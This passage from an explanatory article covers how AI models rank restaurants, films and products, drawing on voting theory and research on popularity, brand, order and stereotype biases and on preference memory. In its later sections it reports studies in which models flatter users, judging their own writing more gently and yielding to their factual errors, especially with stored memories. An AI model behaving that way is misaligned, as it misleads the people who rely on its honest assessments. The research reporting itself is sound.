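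Removing a dish can also change the order of the others. If the kitchen runs out of C, the two diners who wanted it switch to B, and B now has more first choices than A. The Borda count has a similar problem. It puts A just ahead of C, but if B is off the menu, C beats A 5–4. Head-to-head results don't depend on what else is available, which helps when a user keeps adding and removing options.

The Borda count and head-to-head majorities both rank B as the best dish here, but the two methods can produce different winners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. Candidate A has the most first choices, C beats every other candidate head to head, and B has the highest Borda score. B loses to C by only 11–10 but beats D 21–0, and the Borda count rewards large margins. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet began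 the argument in the eighteenth century over which candidate should win, and scholars still take both sides. According to the encyclopedia, results in the theory of voting suggest that no method is best in all situations.

Sometimes head-to-head majorities don't produce an order at all. Suppose three diners rank the dishes like this:

- Ana: A, B, C
- Ben: B, C, A
- Chloe: C, A, B

Ana and Chloe prefer dish A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a loop called a Condorcet cycle. Whichever dish the model ranks first, two of the three diners prefer the same other dish. The Borda count gives each dish three points, correctly producing a tie.

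Hardly anyone has eaten at all five ramen shops, so a model will seldom have complete rankings. It can break each diner's partial ranking into pairs and use the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate each shop's strength. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, this gives the same order as the Borda count, because both then rank shops by how many comparisons they win.

Review sites collect scores instead of rankings, and the usual way to combine scores is to average them. The median, or middle score, is harder for one person to move. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, five voters grade three candidates from 0 to 4. One voter who thinks C deserves 3 and A deserves 2 can instead give them 4 and 1, which changes the winner by average from A to C but leaves the medians the same. The median is therefore useful when a few owners may be writing fake reviews, though voters can sometimes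 manipulate it too.

A model can usually try two or three rules in an instant. If they all put the same shop first, it doesn't need to mention them. If they don't, the group has no clear favourite, and the model should tell the user.

### Reporting the spread

The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the average, measures how divided a group is. In the earlier example of two shops that both averaged 7, it is 0 for the shop that everyone rated 7 and 3 for the shop whose diners disagreed. Most users would find "half the diners gave it 10 and half gave it 4" more helpful than a standard deviation of 3.

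The AI can also summarize the nine diners' opinions: "B is the safest choice. Four of nine diners liked A best, but the other five liked it least." If the diners split into recognisable groups, such as tourists and locals, a separate ranking for each group is better than a combined one.

The model should give little weight to small gaps between average scores. Suppose two shops have 100 reviews each, and individual scores typically differ from their shop's average by about one star. Each average is then uncertain by about 0.1 stars (1 divided by the square root of 100). A shop that leads by 0.1 stars could easily fall behind after another hundred reviews, so the model should call the two shops tied.

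### Whose consensus does a model remember?

A model often answers from what it retained from training, with no reviews in front of it. Jee and Shaw's film test helps to show whose opinions such an answer resembles. They used 40 acclaimed hits (films on both the critics' list and the box-office list), 80 acclaimed but obscure films, and 80 hits that were not on the critics' list. The median number of user votes on IMDb was about 26,000 for the obscure films, 313,000 for the hits without acclaim, and 1.2 million for the acclaimed hits.

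If models favoured whatever people discuss most, the hits without acclaim should have beaten the obscure films. The opposite happened in all eight models. This table shows how often the obscure films won these match-ups:

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 70.3% | 87.8% |
| Anthropic | 65.6% | 77.7% |
| Mistral | 77.1% | 84.1% |
| Alibaba | 66.3% | 79.7% |

Across the models, *Spirited Away*, *The Godfather* and *Portrait of a Lady on Fire* were among the top five films, and *The Angry Birds Movie* and *Cars 2* were near the bottom. Acclaimed hits ranked well above the hits without acclaim, but not consistently above the obscure films.

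Larger models may favour obscure films more because they know more about them. If so, size should make little difference when both films are famous. This was true for OpenAI and Mistral, where the acclaimed hits' win rate against other hits changed by less than one percentage point. For Anthropic and Alibaba, it rose by 11.5 and 8.5 points, so something besides knowledge of obscure films must have changed.

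The three groups of films also differ in age, how much people write about them and how much viewers like them. Jee and Shaw separated these influences with regression, which estimates how strongly each feature is associated with a higher score when the others stay the same. They started with the groups alone and added one feature at a time. The table gives each group's strength score relative to the acclaimed hits, in standard deviations.

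| Features included | Acclaimed obscure films | Hits without acclaim | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group only | −0.22 | −1.19 | 27% |
| Plus release period | −0.14 | −1.14 | 30% |
| Plus number of IMDb votes | +0.64 | −0.80 | 40.5% |
| Plus IMDb user rating | +0.55 | −0.15 | 54% |

The obscure films score slightly below the acclaimed hits, but the regression predicts that they would score well above the hits if both had the same number of votes. This is because films with more votes tend to score higher, and the obscure films nearly match the hits with about one forty-seventh as many.

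Controlling for user ratings removes most of the models' penalty for hits without acclaim. IMDb users also rate these films lower, with a median of about 7.0 against 7.8 for obscure acclaimed films, so the penalty mostly reflects viewers' opinions rather than popularity itself. Still, an obscure acclaimed film is 0.7 standard deviations ahead of a hit without acclaim from the same period with the same votes and rating, so critics' opinions seem to matter beyond what viewers' ratings explain.

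These results are correlations, and some of the comparisons are shaky. Only 12 of the 80 obscure films are in English, compared with 69 of the 80 hits without acclaim. The regressions control for release period but not language, so some of the apparent effect of acclaim could be a preference for foreign-language cinema. Vote counts also differ so much between the groups that a comparison "at equal votes" relies heavily on the formula being right. Votes are also just a proxy for how much text about a film the models saw in training. Jee and Shaw got a similar result when they added the number of Wikipedia edits, but edits and votes are so closely correlated that this is a weak check.

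The regressions also can't explain why an obscure film would rank above an acclaimed hit with the same number of votes. Commercial success may add nothing once critics approve of a film, training text may under-represent obscure films, or models may rank a film lower for being commercially successful. The regressions can't show whether the same pattern holds for books or music, or for questions in other languages.

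The wording of the question mattered more than any of this. In the four larger models, asking which film the model preferred, liked more or found closer to its taste gave similar rankings, with average correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. Asking which film it would recommend to a general audience gave a ranking that correlated with the others at only about 0.26 to 0.31. Someone who wants the public's consensus should therefore ask for it explicitly. But the low correlation shows only that the rankings differ, so a developer would still need to compare the general-audience ranking with real audience scores to see whether it matches public taste.

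### Recalling a consensus or looking it up

Models recall names roughly in proportion to how often they appeared in training text, according to research that *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) summarises. A model's memory is therefore more reliable for Dostoevsky than for a ramen shop. For well-known films, a model may even have memorised entries from datasets. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) cites memorisation rates of 81% for GPT-4 and 13% for Llama 3.1 405B on MovieLens-1M, a public collection of film ratings. A model that can reproduce these entries doesn't necessarily average them when it ranks films.

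In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) gave a model the same 2,010 requests for recommendations in large American cities twice, once from memory and once with web search. Search raised the share of recommended doctors who matched a real clinician in that city from 11% to 64%. For hospitals, which have far more written about them, the share rose only from 48% to 53%.

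These figures understate how many of the names were real, because a doctor in a suburb didn't count as a match. But the matching was equally strict with and without search, so it can't explain the large improvement for doctors. Restaurants usually have more online coverage than individual doctors, though a shop that opened last month may have almost none.

Looking things up also introduces a bias toward places with more information online. The restaurants in Ibrahim and Zaki's test had three to five times as many reviews as a typical one, but their ratings were at most a tenth of a star higher. Pitenin listed 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali and asked four search-based assistants for recommendations 2,208 times. About 86% of the venues never came up. Venues with more reviews, their own website, listed prices and mentions on other sites were more likely to appear. A higher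 star rating didn't make a venue more likely to appear, but it did help determine the order of those recommended.

Norly, the company that funded and carried out the Bali study, has a commercial interest in the subject, though Pitenin registered the analysis plan before the main data collection. The study is also observational, and a café with many reviews may have merits that its star rating doesn't capture. But the result agrees with Ibrahim and Zaki's, and the music experiment shows how early attention alone could produce large differences in popularity.

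This bias matters most when a user asks an open question such as "where is the best ramen?", because the search then determines which shops the model considers. If the user names five shops to rank, all five are already on the list. For open questions, a developer can borrow a method from *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026), which defines the set of competing brands independently of the model so that any brands the model omits are visible.

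Search results can also be out of date. The assistants in Bali almost never invented a venue, but they recommended permanently closed ones 93 times. Search also costs more, at about eight cents per request in Ibrahim and Zaki's test versus one cent without it. The extra cost is worth paying for restaurants, prices and anything recent, but memory may be enough for the usual critical ranking of Dostoevsky's novels.

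### Well-known brands win ties

Even a ranking built from good data can depend on fame when the items are otherwise equal. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested three models on sets of ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. In each set, one product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. The real brand won all 670 trials, though it would have won only about a tenth of them if the models had chosen at random. The same thing happened with USB cables and batteries.

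A familiar name may be reasonable evidence of quality when a shopper knows nothing else, and Chu and Hou note that the name carries everything a model learned about the brand in training. But a consensus ranking already includes customers' ratings, so adding fame counts some of the same opinions twice.

The advantage was usually easy to overcome. Chu and Hou estimate that an invented brand would win half the time if its rating were just 0.075 stars higher. That figure combines three models that behaved very differently. With the smallest rating lead they tested, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 22% with Claude Sonnet. Even with a much larger lead, it won less than half the time with Claude, so the combined estimate doesn't apply to that model.

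Persuasive writing also helped a brand win. Chu and Hou kept the products identical but added claims, such as a made-up clinical trial, to one invented brand's description. That brand then won 73% of the time, up from about 4%. When all nine invented brands' descriptions included such claims, the real brand again won 94% of the time. A model that looks up opinions therefore needs to separate independent reviews from sellers' text.

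In a small further test, a search step ranked the products by how well they matched the request before the model saw them. The real brand usually ranked near the bottom. When the search passed on only five products, the real brand was never among them, and when it passed on all ten, the real brand won every time. Commercial search systems are more complex, but this shows that the search step can matter more than the model's leanings.

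Other evidence on popularity is mixed. Pitenin cites a 2024 study by Lichtenberg and colleagues that found a recommender based on a language model favoured popular items less than a conventional one did. Either way, a model can avoid much of the problem by reporting ties. If it has to put one item first, it can choose at random and say so.

### When does a crowd's taste help one person?

Even a perfect consensus ranking describes other people's enjoyment. It can still be a good prediction of one user's, because averaging cancels out some individual quirks. Suppose a user would give a soup 5 out of 10, and two other diners gave it 9 and 3. Their squared errors as predictions are 16 and 4, or 10 on average. The average of their scores is 6, with a squared error of only 1. In general,

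squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the opinions

The variance here is 9, and 10 − 9 = 1. By this measure, a crowd's average can't do worse than its members do on average. The average can still be far from what a particular user likes.

*The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste* (Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel et al., 2018) argues that the benefit of averaging other people's opinions depends on how clearly people can tell what they like, how varied the crowd is and how similar its tastes are to the user's. The researchers tested this with music and short films. According to IESE Insight's *Taste Test*, simple averages of other participants' judgments accurately predicted a person's enjoyment in both studies, and 10 to 15 well-chosen opinions could be enough.

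Better predictions of scores don't always give a better ranking. Fujisaki, Honda and Ueda (2022), in *A simple cognitive method to improve the prediction of matters of taste*, asked people how much they liked paintings or pieces of music and how much they thought the public would. The average of the two answers predicted other people's enjoyment better than a person's own liking did. Most of the consistent improvement came from less extreme predictions, and the researchers found no clear gain in how well the predictions correlated with the other person's scores. A ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so moving them all closer to the middle doesn't improve it.

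Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, used data from 14,000 people who had each rated the same 100 jokes. They divided the people into groups of 250 and tried to predict which of two jokes each person would find funnier. Copying the ratings of a random group member was right about 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. With only a handful of a person's own ratings to go on, the best method was to average the ratings of the whole group, or of everyone in it who seemed at all similar. Giving more weight to people with similar tastes began to beat the whole group's average only after about 15 ratings, because with fewer it was hard to tell who was similar.

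The group's average was right more than 70% of the time for people with mainstream tastes, but it did worse than chance for people with unusual tastes, who would have done better to reverse it.

This is a good reason for an assistant to start with the consensus for a new user and not read too much into one or two remarks. The threshold of 15 comes from numerical ratings of jokes and may be quite different for food or novels. Some remarks, such as "I can't stand rich broth", are also more informative than a rating.

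## How to rank by the taste of the user

A model that starts from the crowd's average should move away from it only when it has evidence that a particular user's taste differs. That evidence may include, roughly from strongest to weakest, the user's own statements, their past choices, notes from earlier conversations, ratings by similar people, and clues such as age and nationality.

### Five kinds of evidence

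A user's own statement is the best evidence of their taste, especially if it concerns the items on the list. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared people's forecasts of their own enjoyment with recommender systems' forecasts, using data from the film site MovieLens. Members predicted how they would rate films they said they hadn't seen, and in 551 cases they rated the film at least a day later.

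| Prediction | Correlation with the later rating | Average error, in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Several recommenders combined | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| MovieLens's own prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |
| The film's average rating | 0.25 | 0.86 | 62% |

The last column matters most for rankings. Members clearly beat MovieLens's own system there, but their lead over the combined recommenders was small enough that it could be due to chance. Only 77 members had rated enough films for this comparison. The test also leaves out films that members never watched, which probably include most of the films they would have hated.

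Members might have stuck to their guesses when they later rated the films. To check this, Chen and colleagues looked at 238 cases in which a member had rated a film at least a month before reporting that they hadn't seen it. The guesses can't have influenced these older ratings but still had a correlation of 0.67 with them, though some members may have half remembered the film.

A user's general statements about their taste are less reliable than a guess about one film. "I love Russian novels" may describe the reader someone would like to be, and "I like spicy food" leaves out how spicy.

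Past choices are a useful check on such statements. If a user praises Dostoevsky but only finishes thrillers, the thrillers are better evidence of what to recommend for a long flight. But choices also reflect price, company and what was available, and they are weak evidence about things the user has never tried. A recommender can also partly create the tastes it later learns from. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people's ratings move towards a predicted rating displayed next to the item.

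Past conversations contain both the user's statements and their choices, but the model often has only a short note about them. The note "Prefers light broth" may leave out that the user was talking about a hot day. A good note keeps the user's words, the date and the occasion, which also makes it easier to follow OpenAI's rule about separating stated from inferred preferences.

Recommender systems also predict a user's ratings from those of people who rated the same items similarly. *A recommender network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds* (2024) describes such methods by how many people they consult and how much extra weight they give the most similar ones. Consulting everybody equally gives the consensus. The predictions can mislead when the user has rated only a few items, because there is too little data to identify similar people. A chat assistant seldom has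 other people's ratings, so it has to rely on a general impression that people who like one thing also like another.

Demographic clues are the weakest evidence of a user's taste, even when groups differ. Suppose people of one nationality give spicy food 6.5 out of 10 on average and people of another give it 6.0, and scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. If we pick one person at random from each group, the person from the first group will like spicy food more only about 57% of the time.

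### Combining thin evidence with the crowd's score

Suppose a user's ratings of spicy dishes average 9, while the crowd's average 6. A simple way to combine them is

predicted score = w × user's average + (1 − w) × crowd average

w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of ratings the user has given, and k is the number at which their average counts as much as the crowd's. With k = 4, the prediction changes like this:

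| User's ratings | w | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 8.25 |

In effect, the model adds four imaginary ratings at the crowd's average to the user's real ones, as with the imaginary reviews for new shops.

A developer can estimate k from past ratings. The best value is the variance of one person's ratings around their own average, divided by the variance of different people's averages around the crowd's. If a person's ratings are typically 2 points from their own average, and people's averages are typically 1 point from the crowd's, the variances are 4 and 1, so k is 4. A food that divides people more needs a smaller k, so blue cheese needs a smaller one than bread. If people's averages are typically 2 points from the crowd's, k is 4/4, or 1, and the same two ratings give a prediction of 8.0.

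To rank particular dishes, we can add w times the user's difference from the crowd to each dish's crowd score. Suppose the crowd gives a spicy noodle dish 6.8 and a mild one 7.5. After the user rates one spicy dish 9, the spicy noodles gain 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and stay just behind at 7.4. After a second 9, their total gain is 1.0, and they move ahead at 7.8.

A user who rates all food 3 points higher than other people do hasn't shown a particular liking for spicy food, so the model should subtract that generosity before inferring the user's tastes. Chen and colleagues split a rating into four parts: the item's general appeal, the person's generosity, how well the item suits that person, and random variation between occasions. Generosity doesn't affect the order of one person's list, and nobody can predict the random variation.

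People rarely give numerical ratings in conversation, so a developer has to decide how many ratings a remark should count as. "I can't stand rich broth" might count as ten, a passing compliment as one, and a user's nationality as a small fraction of one. These figures are guesses, but writing them down lets the developer check them against what users later choose. An allergy shouldn't go into the average, since high ratings from other people can't make up for it.

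### When to ask instead of guessing

Asking a question helps most when the top two options are close and differ in a way that matters to that user. Suppose the model estimates a 55% chance that the user would prefer shop D to shop A, and that they would enjoy the wrong choice 3 points less on a 10-point scale. Searching old conversations might raise the chance of choosing correctly from 55% to 60%, which adds 0.05 × 3, or 0.15, points of expected enjoyment. Asking "Do you feel like a light broth or a rich one?" might raise it from 55% to 90% and add 1.05 points, but it would add nothing if both shops serve light broth.

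In the MovieLens data, adding a member's guess about a film to all the information the recommenders used cut the average squared error by 26%. Members' earlier guesses about other films were no substitute, so it's better to ask about the options on the list than about taste in general. It helped little to also ask members how sure they were. For old films with many ratings, the recommenders predicted at least as well as the members, so asking is less useful there.

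The main drawback of asking users questions is that it tries their patience. MovieLens members ignored 98.8% of the 3 million prompts. Someone who has just asked for a ranking is more likely to answer a question about it, but probably won't answer five.

If the model can ask only a few questions, it should pick ones whose answers also predict other preferences. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first learns from many complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. With each new user, it picks the question that should reduce its uncertainty the most, then uses the answer to update its predictions about the preferences it hasn't asked about. After up to five questions, its replies matched 80.8% of users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a questioner trained by reinforcement learning. The users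 were simulated, and their preferences concerned how to explain medical, mathematical and everyday problems. The method could also work for food, since someone who likes one fermented dish may well like another.

Badly chosen questions can make a reply worse. Bose and colleagues cite earlier work in which 29% of leading models' attempts to find out what a user wanted led to replies that matched the user's preferences less well than a generic reply.

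### Do models remember what users like?

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, introduced PrefEval, a test of whether models still follow a preference many turns after the user revealed it. A user might say that they don't like jazz, talk about unrelated subjects for a while, and then ask what to do in New Orleans. The model fails if it recommends a jazz club. PrefEval has 3,000 pairs of preferences and requests across 20 topics, and a judge model checks the replies for violated or invented preferences and for unhelpfulness. These are the scores of the three strongest models on requests for restaurants:

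| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The reminder was a single sentence telling the model to consider the user's stated preferences. It helped so much at ten turns that forgetting can't have been the main problem. The models could retrieve the preference but usually didn't without the reminder. At 300 turns, it still helped only o1-preview.

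These models are now old, but some of the same weaknesses appeared in a newer test. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 1,300 preferences written for 100 invented users. Some users stated a preference directly, while others only hinted at it through complaints and anecdotes spread over several conversations. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini followed preferences better than the other models, but their scores clearly fell as the hints became vaguer and the history longer. Models also had trouble applying a preference to a new area, such as extending a preference for cruelty-free cosmetics to cleaning products.

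Guo and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can make a model seem to know a user's taste better than it does. When a question tests a dislike, three of the four options share the disliked feature, so the model can pick the odd one out without knowing anything about the user.

A model can also store a preference that the user no longer has. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulated six months of conversations in which life events changed people's preferences. One user likes Socratic discussion but wants direct advice after she becomes a chief executive. She mentions the new job but never says that her preference has changed. The model then chooses among five replies, one of which suits the old preference.

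The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and all 25 picked the outdated reply more often than if their errors had been spread evenly. On a smaller set of 200 questions, the newer Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5% and GPT-6 Astra 28.5%. Li and colleagues deliberately made the questions hard by keeping only those that five models got wrong without the history. The questions are also partly a matter of opinion. When three people tried to work out 60 of the new preferences, the majority agreed with the intended answer 87% of the time.

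Giving the two newer models only the relevant conversations didn't help. Adding a sentence that stated the change outright raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. An assistant that learns that a user has a new job, a baby or a diagnosis should treat related preferences as doubtful and ask about them when they matter.

Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks to see how often real preferences change. After 17.5% of the planned events that took place, two to five of six related preferences moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may have occurred because people often rate the same thing differently on different days.

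Most of these tests check whether a reply respects a preference, which is easier to score than the order of a whole list. *GraphRAG-IRL* (2026) tested the order, on 2,000 users in a dataset of short videos. A conventional recommender chose 20 videos for each user and Claude Opus 4.6 reordered them. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when videos the user liked are near the top. Claude's lists scored 0.246 without a profile of the user and 0.347 with one. The best system that included Claude scored 0.354, barely more than the 0.351 of a version with no language model. An app with detailed records of its users' choices should probably let a conventional recommender do most of the ranking.

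### Do they know when a taste doesn't apply?

A user who hates rich broth may be choosing a restaurant for a friend who loves it. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether models use a stored preference only when it fits the situation. It contains 1,227 pairs of situations with the same preference and the same request, where the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. One pair concerns a coffee lover who insists on single-origin beans brewed by hand and wants advice on what to buy at a market. In the situation where the preference shouldn't guide the answer, the user has only enough credit left for the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

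Models first chose among four prepared replies, then wrote their own. The table shows how often they chose correctly in both situations, and how often their written answers used the preference in both.

| Model | Both choices right | Both written answers right | Preference used in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
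| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

The scoring of written answers was stricter, so the first two columns aren't directly comparable. Lu and colleagues also left out answers that covered both possibilities, such as "X if you're alone, Y if you have company", which some users would find helpful. But in most of the remaining pairs, the models used the preference when they shouldn't have.

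The models tested in PrefEval mostly ignored preferences, while the newer models tested in PairPref used them too much. Some of the difference comes from the tests rather than the models. PrefEval buried the preference in a long conversation, whereas PairPref put it in a list of 16 memories supplied with every request.

Other tests found similar overuse. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave models stored preferences for things like jokes, emojis and nicknames, then asked for formal letters to recipients such as tax officials and loan officers. GPT-5.2 applied 41% of the preferences it should have left out, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86%. Telling the models to use only suitable preferences cut Gemini's rate to 13%, and it still used nearly as many of the suitable ones. A similar instruction worked less well in PairPref, where GPT-6 Astra still used the preference in both written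 answers 54% of the time. This may be because it is easier to see that a tax official doesn't want jokes than that a remembered taste in coffee no longer fits.

The most useful precaution is to find out who the list is for and what the occasion is before consulting notes about the user. If the list is for a friend, the user's dislike of rich broth is irrelevant unless the user is eating too.

### Recommendations that follow a stereotype

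Models also use demographic clues even when they have much better evidence about users, such as their stated interests. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) tested which degree courses Llama and Gemma, two families of downloadable models, recommended to different people. Both matched men's stated interests better than women's. Gemma did worst for transgender users, who were more likely to get suggestions such as social work when they asked about computer science. Even when the request emphasised a strong engineering background, women and transgender users got many suggestions in social policy.

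Recommendations in other areas change with identity too. *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2024) found that suggested films, songs and books varied with gender, age, occupation and culture. *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) looked for words that were unusually common in each group's product suggestions. For nonbinary people, these words included "inclusive", "reusable" and "skincare", while men's suggestions had no distinctive words.

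This risk exists even when users don't state their identity. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024) compared requests in which users stated their race, implied it or gave no sign of it. It checked the racial make-up of the places and institutions that chatbots recommended, and concluded that a user's identity biases the results.

It is sometimes right to give different groups different recommendations. If a user says they have just moved from Turkey and miss the food at home, that is a reason to recommend Turkish restaurants, but a Turkish name alone is not. A name is even weaker evidence of taste than nationality, because it only suggests where a person comes from. If names identify the right one of two nationalities 80% of the time, the 57% in the earlier example falls to about 54%.

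In the weighting formula, a clue this weak should have almost no effect, and none once the user has said anything about what they like. In the degree recommendations, however, stereotypes outweighed the interests and skills that users had described.

### Judging what the user made

A model can use a user's taste to decide which poem comes first on their reading list, but that taste shouldn't change how good it says the user's own poem is. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that assistants of the time often let what users said about a text affect their assessment of it. The researchers asked for comments on poems, arguments and solutions to maths problems, keeping the text the same but varying whether the user said they liked it, disliked it, had written it or hadn't written it. Feedback became more positive when the user said they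 liked or had written the text, and more negative when they said they disliked it.

Newer models still soften their judgments in this way. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) presented the same accounts of experiences, actions and opinions either as the user's own or as someone else's. The models judged the user's own accounts more gently, and were gentler still when they had information about the user's emotional state. A kinder tone may be right for someone who is struggling, but the assessment shouldn't change.

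Long conversations and memory often make the problem worse. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 students. They asked five models for advice about personal conflicts, with and without this background, and measured how often the models avoided saying that the user had done anything wrong. A memory profile of the user raised that rate by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini, but GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. In Llama 4 Scout, the rate rose by 15% even when the background was an invented conversation unrelated to the user.

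The way an assistant stores memories also affects how sycophantic it is. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems and found more sycophancy than when the models read the earlier conversations themselves. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from a conversation, possibly because a short note drops the user's doubts, so that "I wonder if my novel is any good" is stored as "is writing a novel".

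*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that memory made GPT-4o-mini much worse at resisting users' factual errors. Its score fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 45 with each of four memory systems. *PersistBench* (2026) describes three ways in which stored notes can have this effect: the model may echo a belief, flatter the user's view of themselves, or defer to expertise they claim to have. A note that someone is a published poet could lead the model to do all three when that person asks about a new poem.

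These tests of memory used advice and factual questions rather than creative work, so they don't show how much a stored profile would change feedback on a poem. Feedback on poems may well be more easily swayed, because no correct answer constrains the model.

Developers can also cause the problem through their instructions. For a study that included feedback on people's email drafts, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) created a sycophantic assistant partly by telling it to be "warm, validating, agreeable, and supportive", an instruction many companies would willingly give their own assistants.

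A safer design has the model judge the poem before it sees anything about the user except their aims, then use what else it knows about them to decide how to explain the judgment. If the user wanted to write a nonsense rhyme for a four-year-old, the model should judge the poem as one.

### Does matching tastes narrow them?

Ranking by taste can preserve a user's mistaken first impressions, and mistaken dislikes last longer than mistaken likes. Suppose a user's only thick pork ramen came from a bad shop and they gave it 3, while the crowd gives such ramen 7. With k = 4, the model's prediction drops to 6.2. If that is low enough to keep pork ramen off the list, the user won't try it again and the model won't get a second rating that could correct the first. Had the user overrated the pork ramen instead, the model would have recommended more of it, and the user's later ratings would soon have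 corrected the prediction.

There is little direct evidence that AI assistants narrow people's choices. Hu and colleagues asked models several different questions about each of a user's interests and measured how varied the replies were. GPT-4o-mini's replies scored 72 out of 100 for variety without memory and between 54 and 63 with it. Memory can therefore make replies more alike, but the study doesn't show that people then try fewer things. Some similarity is also reasonable when all the questions come from one person.

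A model can counter narrowing by reserving a place on the list for a well-reviewed shop of a different kind. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the user will choose again. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the user would like pork ramen 2 points more than their usual bowl, and an 80% chance that they would like it 2 points less. Trying it once carries an expected loss of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points. If they do like it, they gain 2 points on this visit and every later one, which is an expected gain of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points per visit. Trying it is therefore worthwhile if they will eat ramen more than four times, counting this one. The reserved place suits someone who has ramen every week, but not a tourist with one evening in the city.

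The reserved place can go to a kind of shop the user has tried only once or never. It may achieve little at the end of a long list, since many people only look at the first few entries.

If a user says they don't want variety, a model should respect that. It should also leave out experimental picks when a bad choice would matter a lot, as with an anniversary dinner. For a regular lunch, it's worth using one recommendation in five to find out whether the user dislikes pork ramen or only disliked it at one bad shop.

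## How to find out whether a model has a judgment of its own

A model asked which of two ramen shops it prefers will usually name one, even if it has no preference. One answer is therefore weak evidence of a judgment. If the model has a judgment of its own, it should name the same shop when the user swaps the order, rewords the question or asks again. Its choices should also form a ranking, with few loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. That ranking shouldn't be copied from a list it learned in training.

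A judgment can pass all these tests and still be bad, just as a person can have firm, unusual opinions about soup and still judge it poorly. To find out whether a model's rankings are any good, we have to compare them with experts' opinions or with what happens later.

### Swapping the order

Blumer and colleagues found that when Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between two first names, it picked whichever came first 82% of the time. If the names themselves made no difference, it would pick the same name in both orders only by choosing the first slot one time and the second slot the other. The probability of that is

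2 × 0.82 × 0.18 ≈ 0.30

A coin toss would pick the same name 50% of the time, so on this test the model does worse than chance.

The names did make some difference. In 65% of comparisons, the model chose the name that was more common among babies born in 2020. But a model that picks the first slot 82% of the time can pick the same name in both orders in at most 36% of pairs. In those pairs it picks the first slot half the time, so it would have to pick the first slot every time in the rest, because 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.82.

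Testers can cancel out order effects by asking the question in both orders and averaging the results. Suppose a model picks shop A 87% of the time when A comes first and 23% when it comes second. The average is 55%, so the model leans slightly towards A. A ranking based on these averages may be accurate, but it hides how the model behaves with a real user, who asks once and mostly gets back whichever shop they typed first.

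The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* ranks people, companies and countries by how much various models favour them. It presents every pair to a model in both orders and counts the pair as a tie if the model's choice changes. But it asks each question only once in each order, so a model that chose at random would still seem to have a favourite in half of the pairs.

Order effects also vary with the subject. GPT-5 Mini chose the first of two baby names 51% of the time, but the first of two invented city names only 39% of the time. A tester therefore can't measure a model's order effect on one subject and use it to correct the results on every other.

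The labels on the options can matter too. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave 30 models choices between short-term and long-term rewards, swapping the order and changing the labels from "a" and "b" to "x" and "y". If either change flips a model's choice, the paper treats that choice as a response to the format rather than a preference. This rule is a little strict for a single pair, because a model that finds two options equally good has to break the tie somehow. It works better for a whole set of pairs, some of which should have a clear winner.

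### Asking again

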